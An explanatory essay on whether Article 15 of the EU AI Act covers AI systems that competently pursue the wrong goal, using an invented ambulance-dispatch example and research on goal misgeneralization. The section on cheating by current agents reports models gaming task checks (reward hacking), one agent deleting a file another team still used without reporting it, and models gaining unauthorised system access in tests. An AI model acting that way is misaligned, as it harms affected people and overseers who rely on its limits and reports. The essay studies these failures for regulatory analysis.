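# Article 15 of the EU AI Act and AI systems that competently pursue the wrong goal

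## What Article 15 requires, and of whom

Article 15 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires the suppliers of certain AI systems to make them accurate, robust and secure against attack. Does that duty cover a system that competently pursues the wrong goal? An invented example is a dispatch system that was meant to send ambulances to the most urgent call but has learned to send them to the nearest one.

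Nothing in this invented system is broken in the everyday sense. It classifies calls correctly, finds the fastest roads and never crashes. When the nearest call is also the most urgent, it gives the answer its maker wanted. At other times, it sends an ambulance to a sprained ankle two streets away before a cardiac arrest across town. This is a wrong-goal failure, in which a system keeps its skills but uses them for an objective its maker did not intend.

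The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk for AI systems under the Act, from banned practices to systems with minimal or no risk. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, the level just below the banned practices. It is the last of the requirements for these systems in Articles 8 to 15, which also cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, transparency and human oversight.

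### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 of Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, sets out the general duty that a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. It gives no numerical thresholds. The basis for judging what is appropriate is in Article 8(1), which EdLaw's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces from the official consolidated text. Article 8(1) says that compliance with all the requirements takes into account the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

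For the invented dispatch system, the required level therefore depends on what sending ambulances to emergencies demands and on what competent developers can currently do. Because Article 15 refers to the state of the art, a provider can argue that it does not require detecting a wrong objective before a system goes into use if nobody in the field can do so reliably. Once good methods exist, the same text requires more, without an amendment.

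The Act does not define robustness. A workable meaning is that a system maintains its performance when conditions change or something goes wrong. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds that earlier legal work on the Act paid little attention to either subject, and identifies shortcomings in Article 15.

Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities (the institutes responsible for weights, measures and measuring instruments) to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. It places no duty on suppliers. Paragraph 3 requires suppliers to declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. Article 15 names no metric, so suppliers have room to choose a flattering one.

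Paragraph 4 matters most for the invented dispatch system. Its first subparagraph requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur inside the system or in its environment, in particular through its interaction with people or other systems. This standard appears stricter than the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1. But it applies only to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the Act defines none of those words. The main question of interpretation is whether a learned preference for the nearest call counts as one of them.

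Under the second subparagraph, robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", for example backup or fail-safe plans. The word "may" makes these solutions optional, so a provider can achieve the required robustness in another way.

The third subparagraph applies only to systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the system's later input. The Act calls this a feedback loop, and developers must have measures in place to mitigate any that remain. If the provider of the invented dispatch system froze its model before delivery, this subparagraph does not apply, even if the system sends ambulances to the wrong patients.

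Paragraph 5 deals with cybersecurity. High-risk systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, by poisoning the training data for instance, or by feeding in inputs designed to cause a mistake. It is not in play in the dispatch example because nobody attacked the system, which picked up its objective in ordinary training. (The list of threats in paragraph 5 does end with the loose words "model flaws", and a badly learned objective could pass for one. The list sits in a paragraph about attackers and vulnerabilities, though, so it is a thin thread to hang a general duty on.)

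### Who has to comply

The grammatical subject in most of Article 15 is the AI system, and paragraph 4 requires technical and organisational measures without naming who must take them. Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for ensuring that a high-risk system meets these requirements.

The current text, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. The company that sells the invented dispatch system is therefore its provider. The ambulance service that buys it is a deployer, meaning whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, and Article 15 puts no duty on deployers. An ambulance service that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer,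 because the definition of a provider includes public authorities and "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

All of this applies only if the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

One route is for AI systems covered by product law. The system must be a product under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must have to undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. Medical devices fall under one of those laws. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and changed what counts as a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of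 people or property, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers them. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify unless its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. So to classify a borderline component, someone has to decide whether competently pursuing the wrong goal is a malfunction.

The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which includes exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and, in point 5(d), emergency dispatch. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* summarises point 5(d) as covering AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritises first responders, or triages emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the point its own subsection. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no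 significant risk of harm, but a system that decides who gets an ambulance first is unlikely to qualify.

General-purpose systems fit this scheme less well, because a chat assistant that customers can use for almost any task has no single use to look up in a list. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including contracts, terms of service and sales material. If those documents present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat its intended purpose as including those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples and product positioning promote the disclaimed uses.

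DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks the presumption may be hard to overcome. Many providers advertise their systems for the kinds of work that Annex III addresses, such as recruitment and public-sector decisions. The draft is not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in it that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

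If the draft's approach survives, the provider of an assistant sold for every purpose would owe Article 15's duties across every high-risk use, but may never have written down what a good result looks like in any of them. This could make wrong-goal failures harder for an inspector to recognize than in the invented dispatch system, which has a single purpose to check against.

A buyer can also take over the provider's role. Under Article 25(1), this happens when someone puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if an ambulance service used an office assistant to rank emergency calls, Article 15 would then bind the ambulance service, provided the assistant's maker had properly excluded high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus added a duty for the original provider in such cases to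 tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes". This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

Providers judge for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, and market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market, supervise that judgement. However, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole competence to supervise AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. There are exceptions, such as AI in regulated products, but emergency dispatch is not one of them. The AI Office would therefore supervise a large AI developer that sold a dispatch system running on its own model.

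### Purpose, objective and performance

Three of the Act's definitions are central to any argument about wrong goals. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It may operate with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment.

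Under the Act, an objective can be implicit, so a system can have one that nobody wrote down. If the invented dispatch system reliably picks the nearest call, then reaching the nearest call is a fair description of its objective, whatever the engineers had in mind. Recital 12 also states that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose.

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends it, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. The system's objective, by contrast, shows in its behaviour. In the dispatch example, the provider's documents specify prioritising the most urgent call, but the system prioritises the nearest.

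A provider could defend itself by arguing that the intended use was dispatching ambulances and that the system does dispatch them, since Article 3(12) defines the purpose as a *use*, which is less specific than a goal. This defence looks weak if the instructions say that the system ranks calls by urgency, because the ranking is then part of the specified use. It looks much stronger if they say only that the system will "optimise ambulance dispatch". The Commission's draft guidelines ask providers to describe the system's functions so as to leave "no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use", which would considerably limit this defence. Still, the provider writes the standard against which others will judge its system, so it may benefit from describing the system vaguely.

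Finally, Article 3(18) defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". Under this definition, a system that skilfully does something other than its intended purpose has poor performance. This includes the invented dispatch system, although an engineer might say that it performs superbly at the wrong task.

This supports the argument that Article 15 covers wrong goals, though less than it might seem. The defined noun, "performance", appears in Article 15 only twice, in the paragraph on benchmarks ("performance metrics") and in the one on attackers. Paragraph 1 uses the verb, requiring systems to "perform consistently" in respect of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would be odd not to read the verb in light of the noun, but the sentence on errors, faults and inconsistencies contains neither word.

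### Recitals and standards

Two other kinds of text affect what Article 15 means in practice. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law in which the legislators give their reasons. They are usually seen, as in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, as not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page gives the recital that accompanies the general duty in Article 15. It repeats that the appropriate level depends on intended purpose and the state of the art, and urges providers to communicate the expected performance without "misunderstandings or misleading statements".

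A recital can help clarify an article, but it cannot create a duty that no article contains. Recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus lists the risks that the requirements for high-risk systems address, including "unpredictable model behaviour" and "poor robustness or accuracy". A dispatch system that turns out to favour the nearest call fits the first phrase rather well. But the recital covers the requirements as a whole, without linking each risk to a particular article. It also dates from 2026, so it is weak evidence of what legislators meant by the words they chose in 2024.

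Harmonised standards have more practical force. The Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write a technical standard that turns a legal requirement into concrete tests and procedures, and then cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may show compliance in another way, but few will want to, because that is more work and less certain.

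Because Article 15 is worded so openly, the standard may matter more in practice than the legal text. If a cited standard on robustness tested only for noisy inputs and hardware faults, the provider of the invented dispatch system could pass every test and be presumed to comply. An authority that thought "errors" included wrong goals would then have to argue against that presumption. The standards have come late, which is the main reason the dates of application have moved. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on how to comply with the requirements themselves, but these would be no more binding than its guidelines on classification.

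### When the duties start to apply

Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators cited delays in standards, in guidance and in setting up the national authorities.

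The European Parliament approved the amending regulation on 16 June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The act is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

It left the wording of Article 15 alone. The amendments to the requirements for high-risk systems stop at Article 11, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the copy by EdLaw, has the same five paragraphs as before. Some changes elsewhere do affect how far the article reaches:

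- For AI in regulated products, the Commission can now limit the application of specific requirements, those of Article 15 included, where the product's own law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.
- Machinery has left the Act's direct reach almost entirely. The Commission must write requirements that reflect Article 15 and its neighbours into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.
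- A system that satisfies the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This does nothing for accuracy or robustness.

Of these, only the last might affect emergency dispatch. The rules for systems already in use do affect it. The Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Once a provider has lawfully supplied a single unit before those dates, this exemption lets it keep supplying others of the same type and model for as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

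Suppose the invented dispatch system goes live in the autumn of 2027. If its intended users are public ambulance services, the provider must make it comply with Article 15 by August 2030, or when its design first changes significantly, if that is sooner. If the system is meant only for private ambulance companies and its design never changes significantly, Article 15 would never apply to it, and it could keep sending ambulances to the nearest call indefinitely.

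## How a capable system comes to pursue the wrong goal

The hypothetical dispatch system learned to favour the nearest call during training, without anyone programming it to. This could have happened even if all the feedback it received was correct.

Training adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well on a set of examples. The score depends only on what the system does in those examples, so two goals that lead to the same actions there get the same score. Suppose the invented provider trains its system on past emergencies. Each one is a choice between two waiting calls, and doctors have marked which was more urgent. In most of them, the more urgent call was also the nearer. A system that picks the more urgent call will score well on these examples, but so will one that picks the nearer call. Training may produce either system, or one that mixes the two goals, and the provider will see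 a good score in each case.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains this in terms of the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. Two settings of those numbers can both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which setting training arrives at depends on what is easier for that kind of network to learn, and partly on chance, because training starts from random numbers. The difference can stay hidden until the system is used in situations unlike its training examples, a change engineers call distribution shift.

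From here on, the dispatch example uses figures, which are also invented. Each decision is between two waiting calls. The system picks the nearer call 99% of the time and the farther one 1% of the time, for reasons unrelated to urgency. In the provider's tests, the nearer call is also the more urgent in 95% of decisions. Then a new suburb opens on the edge of the city, with several nursing homes and no ambulance station, and the nearer call is the more urgent in only 60% of decisions. The system's accuracy drops, although it still chooses in the same way.

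### The CoinRun experiment

The classic demonstration of this uses a video game called CoinRun. An agent (a program that chooses actions) starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program earns numerical rewards. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

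They then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, even though all its rewards had come from reaching coins.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in only 2% of training levels made the agents pursue the coin far more reliably, and higher percentages helped further. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin missed it a little less often than an agent blind to coins would have, so the coin had some influence on them.

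Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must be met for an agent to learn the wrong goal when the right one earns just as much reward in training. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire skills that carry over to new situations, and there must be a proxy, meaning another goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. They call these conditions weak, because almost every real-world problem requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They expect the agent to learn the proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because it brings reward more often along the way.

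The invented dispatch system gets distance as a single number but has to infer urgency from what a frightened caller says, so it may well learn to use distance first.

The same thing can happen without video games or rewards. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask the user for their values. It also did well with one or three unknowns. But when they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had told it the value of 6, even though its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

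A system can learn the wrong goal even when its training record contains enough information to identify the right one, as happened in another of Shah and colleagues' experiments. Their agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. They trained it in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and tested it over 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although no shield had ever earned it a point. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include time without monsters, did not have this problem.

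### What counts as a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in new conditions earns little of the intended reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". In their formal version, they count a case as goal misgeneralization if the agent scores badly and its path is more probable assuming it came from something pursuing a goal than assuming it came from a device that merely follows fixed reactions.

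The researchers checked this on artificial paths across a small grid. A path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. A path that wandered at random because its starting point had moved had a probability of 0.07. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues also require that, in the new conditions, the system is still capable of achieving the intended goal, while its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. They count a system as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. They call this test provisional. Their definition applies to any system that learns, whereas Langosco and colleagues wrote theirs for reinforcement learning.

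The capability requirement would matter for a different dispatch system, one that can't tell a cardiac arrest from a sprained ankle and reliably picks the nearest call instead. This could still be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues would say that the system lacks a skill. The system in the running example classifies calls correctly, so it has what it needs to choose by urgency, and both definitions cover it. That should make it harder for its provider to argue that ranking calls by urgency was beyond the technology of the day.

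Shah and colleagues define a system's goal by its behaviour, so the word can apply to a trained network even though the network is only a large collection of numbers. Under their definition, the network doesn't need to represent the goal anywhere inside itself or have any desire to pursue it. Saying that the invented system has the goal of reaching the nearest call means that it makes the choices a system built for that purpose would make, and that this description predicts what it will do next.

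Researchers can test whether a description like this is right. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits "go right" and rules out "go to the wall".

The same experiment gives the objection some support, though. One part of the agent chose actions and another estimated how well things were going. The estimates were highest just before the wall, but the part that chose actions took the agent straight through it. It's hard to say which part reflected the network's real goal. An inspector looking at the dispatch system doesn't need to settle that kind of question, only to show that the system's choices follow distance rather than urgency when the two conflict. The Act's definition of an AI system,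 which allows for implicit objectives, doesn't seem to require more either.

### Wrong rewards and missing skills

A system can also end up with a wrong goal because its developer rewarded the wrong thing, which researchers call reward misspecification or specification gaming. Suppose the invented provider had rewarded short response times. The system would again favour the nearest call. An observer in the control room would see ambulances going to the same wrong addresses, but this time the system would be doing what it had been rewarded for in training.

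Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a wrongly specified reward by scoring the bad behaviour with the developer's own reward. The behaviour scores well if the developer rewarded the wrong thing, and badly if the reward was right but the system learned a proxy. In the dispatch example, the provider could run this test by comparing the system's choices in the new suburb with doctors' judgements of urgency. An outsider would need to know what the provider had rewarded.

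The difference affects how to fix the system. More varied training examples can help if the system learned a proxy from correct feedback, but if the reward itself is wrong, they will mostly teach the system to pursue the wrong goal in more situations.

Real cases can combine faulty feedback with an easily learned proxy. If the dispatchers who marked urgency in the invented record had tended to favour nearby calls, the feedback would have been slightly wrong, and the system could also have easily learned to use distance as a proxy for urgency.

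In a capability failure, by contrast, the system has the right objective but lacks the skill to achieve it. The invented system would fail this way if its map lacked the new suburb's streets and it sent ambulances to random addresses. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, even though it could see its score.

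Following the wrong bot in this game scored considerably worse than doing nothing or moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. Similarly, a dispatch system that pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that crashes, because after a crash the staff would go back to using their telephones. Whether Article 15 treats crashing and pursuing the wrong goal differently depends on the meaning of "errors, faults or inconsistencies".

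### Training on the worst cases

The obvious remedy for goal misgeneralization is to add training examples in which the goals conflict, as Langosco and colleagues did with the moved coins, but someone has to guess which goals the system might confuse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a training method that searches for such examples automatically.

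The method relies on regret, which is the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. An agent that follows a proxy has no regret in levels where the proxy and the intended goal agree, and high regret in levels where following the proxy scores poorly on the intended goal. Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax-regret training adds an adversary, a second process that keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimise that regret. For the invented dispatch system, the adversary would search for the pairs of calls that the system handles worst, and would soon find a pair such as a nearby ankle injury and a distant cardiac arrest.

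Abdel Sadek and colleagues first proved that ordinary training can fail. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the intended goal and the proxy conflict in a share α of training levels, and training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. An agent that always follows the proxy loses nothing where the goals agree, so it loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop with that agent. If the invented provider's training record resembled its tests, the goals would conflict in 5% of decisions, and training that stopped within 0.05 of the best possible average could leave a pure nearest-call rule in place.

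They also proved that minimax-regret training doesn't have this weakness. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of those levels it meets later, regardless of the size of α. The guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can choose from, and it assumes the adversary finds the worst ones.

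The experiments put a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze, each on a 15-by-15 grid. In the first, the mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels in which the goals conflicted from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tested training with no such levels and with only such levels.

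With ordinary training, the mouse kept learning the wrong goal in the corner maze and the key maze until about 10% of levels had a conflict. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this. CoinRun's 2% is therefore not a reliable rule of thumb, and the 5% in the dispatch example may or may not be enough.

The regret-based methods usually needed fewer conflicts. In the corner maze, all of them learned the right goal with conflicts in 1% of levels. The best combination learned it in all three mazes at every share above zero. It used an adversary that could edit levels as well as replay them, and a separate program that worked out the best possible score for each maze, so regret could be calculated exactly. Exact regret is seldom available outside small mazes. When regret was instead estimated from the mouse's best score so far, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the key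 maze. The mouse rarely did well by luck in levels with few chests, so the estimates were misleading.

To use the method, a real provider would also need situations in which the goals conflict, or a way to create them, and a reliable reward in those situations. If the invented provider had no record of distant urgent calls and no way to simulate them, an adversary would have no such situations to find.

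These results give a provider a partial excuse, because Article 15 is tied to the state of the art and nobody can yet promise to prevent goal misgeneralization. But a provider that had any reason to suspect that its system was using distance as a proxy for urgency could have collected cases where the two conflict, and researchers have known since 2022 that this helps.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier research: techniques that help a system keep its skills in new conditions, without fixing its goal, could make the outcome worse. This matters for a robustness duty because a provider could end up with a dispatch system that finds the wrong patient faster, even after working hard and in good faith on robustness in this narrow sense.

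### Cheating by current agents

The AI agents that companies sell in 2026 are very different from agents in small mazes. Some of the most relevant evidence about them comes from tests of how often they cheat. Researchers call this cheating reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a reward-hacking benchmark that gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes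 an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

All the models faced the same scenarios, so differences this large probably come from the models themselves. But a cheating rate is only partial evidence of a learned goal, because it measures behavior, and several goals can lead to the same behavior. The agent that deleted the file may have learned to complete tasks regardless of the consequences, or to satisfy whatever check came next. It also may not have understood that the other team needed the file, which would be a capability failure.

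Cheating also depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents also copied cheats labelled "rejected", which looks more like imitation than the pursuit of a fixed goal, such as getting work accepted by any means. But the effect outlasted the situation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

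Even when a goal explains the cheating, it may not have come from goal misgeneralization. If a developer's training rewarded agents for passing automated checks, and some passed by cheating, the training rewarded cheating because the developer wrote the wrong objective.

Developers sometimes find something like a wrong goal in their own models. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, including their "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The models were pursuing the intended task, but with too little regard for limits that the developer also wanted them to observe. Whether their goal was wrong depends on whether those limits were part of it.

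A low cheating rate doesn't prove that a system has the right goal either. Some cheating goes unnoticed, which is why the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its figures as lower bounds. A test can also reveal a wrong goal only where it and the intended goal lead to different actions. If the invented provider had tested its dispatch system only on emergencies where the nearest call was also the most urgent, it would have found almost nothing wrong.

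## What engineers mean by error, fault and failure

The Act uses the engineering terms "errors" and "faults" without defining them. Engineers define both and distinguish them from "failure", but their definitions vary between branches of engineering. A learned preference for the nearest call is clearly a fault under the broadest definition and a doubtful case under others.

### The chain from fault to failure

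In 1980, two groups of computer scientists set up a joint committee to agree on terms for what goes wrong in computer systems. That work eventually led to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper's definitions start from a system's function, which is "what the system is intended to do". A functional specification describes that function. The system delivers correct service when its behaviour, as users see it, implements the function.

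A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Suppose a programmer forgets to limit the length of a name that customers type in. The missing limit is a fault, and it is dormant until someone enters a very long name. The extra letters then overwrite a price stored next to the name in memory, and the corrupted price is an error. The program fails if it prints a bill with that price, but if it replaces the price with the correct one before printing, the error disappears and no failure follows.

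Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether they arise inside the system or outside it, and whether anyone meant harm. Each viewpoint divides faults into two kinds, which allows 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. Development faults, which matter most here, enter a system while people are building it. They can come from the developers or from their tools. Some are mistakes that the developers don't notice, and others are bad decisions, such as a compromise to save money. People often recognise a bad decision as a fault only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

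### The invented dispatch system, step by step

The invented dispatch system must choose between a sprained ankle nearby and a cardiac arrest across town. It estimates both distances and both urgencies correctly, but gives the ankle higher priority. That ranking inside the system is the error, and the failure occurs when the system sends the crew to the ankle. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a content failure, because the order contains the wrong address, and an unsignalled failure, because the system gives no warning.

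It is harder to say what the fault is. There are at least three candidates:

- **The training data**, which seldom separated urgency from distance.
- **The training objective**, if the provider rewarded short response times instead of correct judgements of urgency.
- **The learned weights**, the numbers inside the network that training adjusted.

Because the cause is "adjudged or hypothesized", naming it takes some judgement. More than one candidate can be right, because a failure in one system can be a fault in the next. The provider's training process is itself a system, whose service is to deliver a model that ranks calls by urgency. The gap in the data is a fault in that process. The process fails when it delivers a model that ranks calls by distance, and that model's weights are then a fault in the dispatch system. For Article 15, the weights are the most useful candidate because paragraph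 4 refers to errors and faults "within the system" and the provider ships the weights.

Weights that favour the nearest call also fit the taxonomy well. Avižienis and colleagues describe a typical software flaw, such as a missing check on the size of an input, as a developmental, internal, human-made, nonmalicious, nondeliberate and permanent software fault, and all of these terms apply to the weights. The fault is human-made even though no human chose the numbers, because human-made faults include omissions and people decided which emergencies to train on. If the provider knew that its record lacked distant emergencies and declined to pay for more, the fault was deliberate.

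The fault is dormant whenever the nearest call is also the most urgent. It was already in the system at delivery, and the new suburb activates it in 40% of decisions, compared with 5% in the provider's tests. An inspector could also activate it on demand by entering pairs of calls in which the more urgent one is farther away.

The taxonomy is less helpful with the Act's remaining word, "inconsistencies". Avižienis and colleagues call a failure inconsistent when different users perceive it differently, and they list inconsistencies among the mistakes a specification can contain. The invented system is wrong in much the same way for everyone, and its specification may be internally consistent.

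### When the specification is wrong

Suppose the provider's specification asked only for the shortest average response time. The invented system could comply by going to the nearest call while the patient with the cardiac arrest waited. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they judge service against the function rather than the document that describes it. The fault is then in the specification. Such faults include omissions, misinterpretations and unwarranted assumptions.

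This makes the taxonomy broad enough to cover a wrong goal, whether it came from a misleading reward or from a proxy the system learned from correct feedback. But someone has to decide what the system was for, perhaps only after it has hurt somebody. The taxonomy acknowledges this, stating that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

### Functional safety

Engineers who work on dangerous machinery have a narrower tradition. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a controller that shuts down an overheating boiler, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both cover functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on such systems working correctly. They define a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part of the system to fail.

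The word "abnormal" doesn't fit a wrong goal well. A memory chip with a flipped bit is in an abnormal condition, but the invented system's weights are the normal result of its provider's training, and every copy of the system has the same weights.

Still, functional safety covers more than parts that break. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes how the field began with random hardware failures and turned to systematic failures as software took over safety functions. It repeats IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure as one with a deterministic link to a cause that can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the documentation or something similar. The invented dispatch system's wrong choices look like systematic failures in this respect, because retraining might fix them but new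 servers would not.

However, they are failures only if the system should have chosen differently, and in functional safety the specification usually determines that. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), a paper on automated driving, describes ISO 26262 as dealing with hazards that arise when a system deviates from its specified behaviour. It also quotes the standard's definition of an error as a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one.

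That definition is easy to apply to perception. A pedestrian is either on the road or not, so engineers can compare the car's output with the truth. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that planning, where the car decides what to do, has no such ground truth. Engineers can only assess how good a plan is, or how far it departs from a desired policy. The invented dispatch system does both perception and planning. Its estimates of distance and urgency can be checked against true values, and they are correct. Its choice of patient is a plan, so engineers need a policy to compare it with before they can call it an error.

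### Hazards when nothing is broken

A car can crash without any part of it failing. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, does not cover such crashes. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), this gap became apparent while the standard was being revised between 2016 and 2018, and a working group wrote what became ISO 21448 to fill it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an automatic emergency brake, explains that functional safety covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from the intended functionality.

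The central term in ISO 21448 is functional insufficiency. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines this as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency (a limitation of technical capability). An insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour only in particular circumstances, called triggering conditions.

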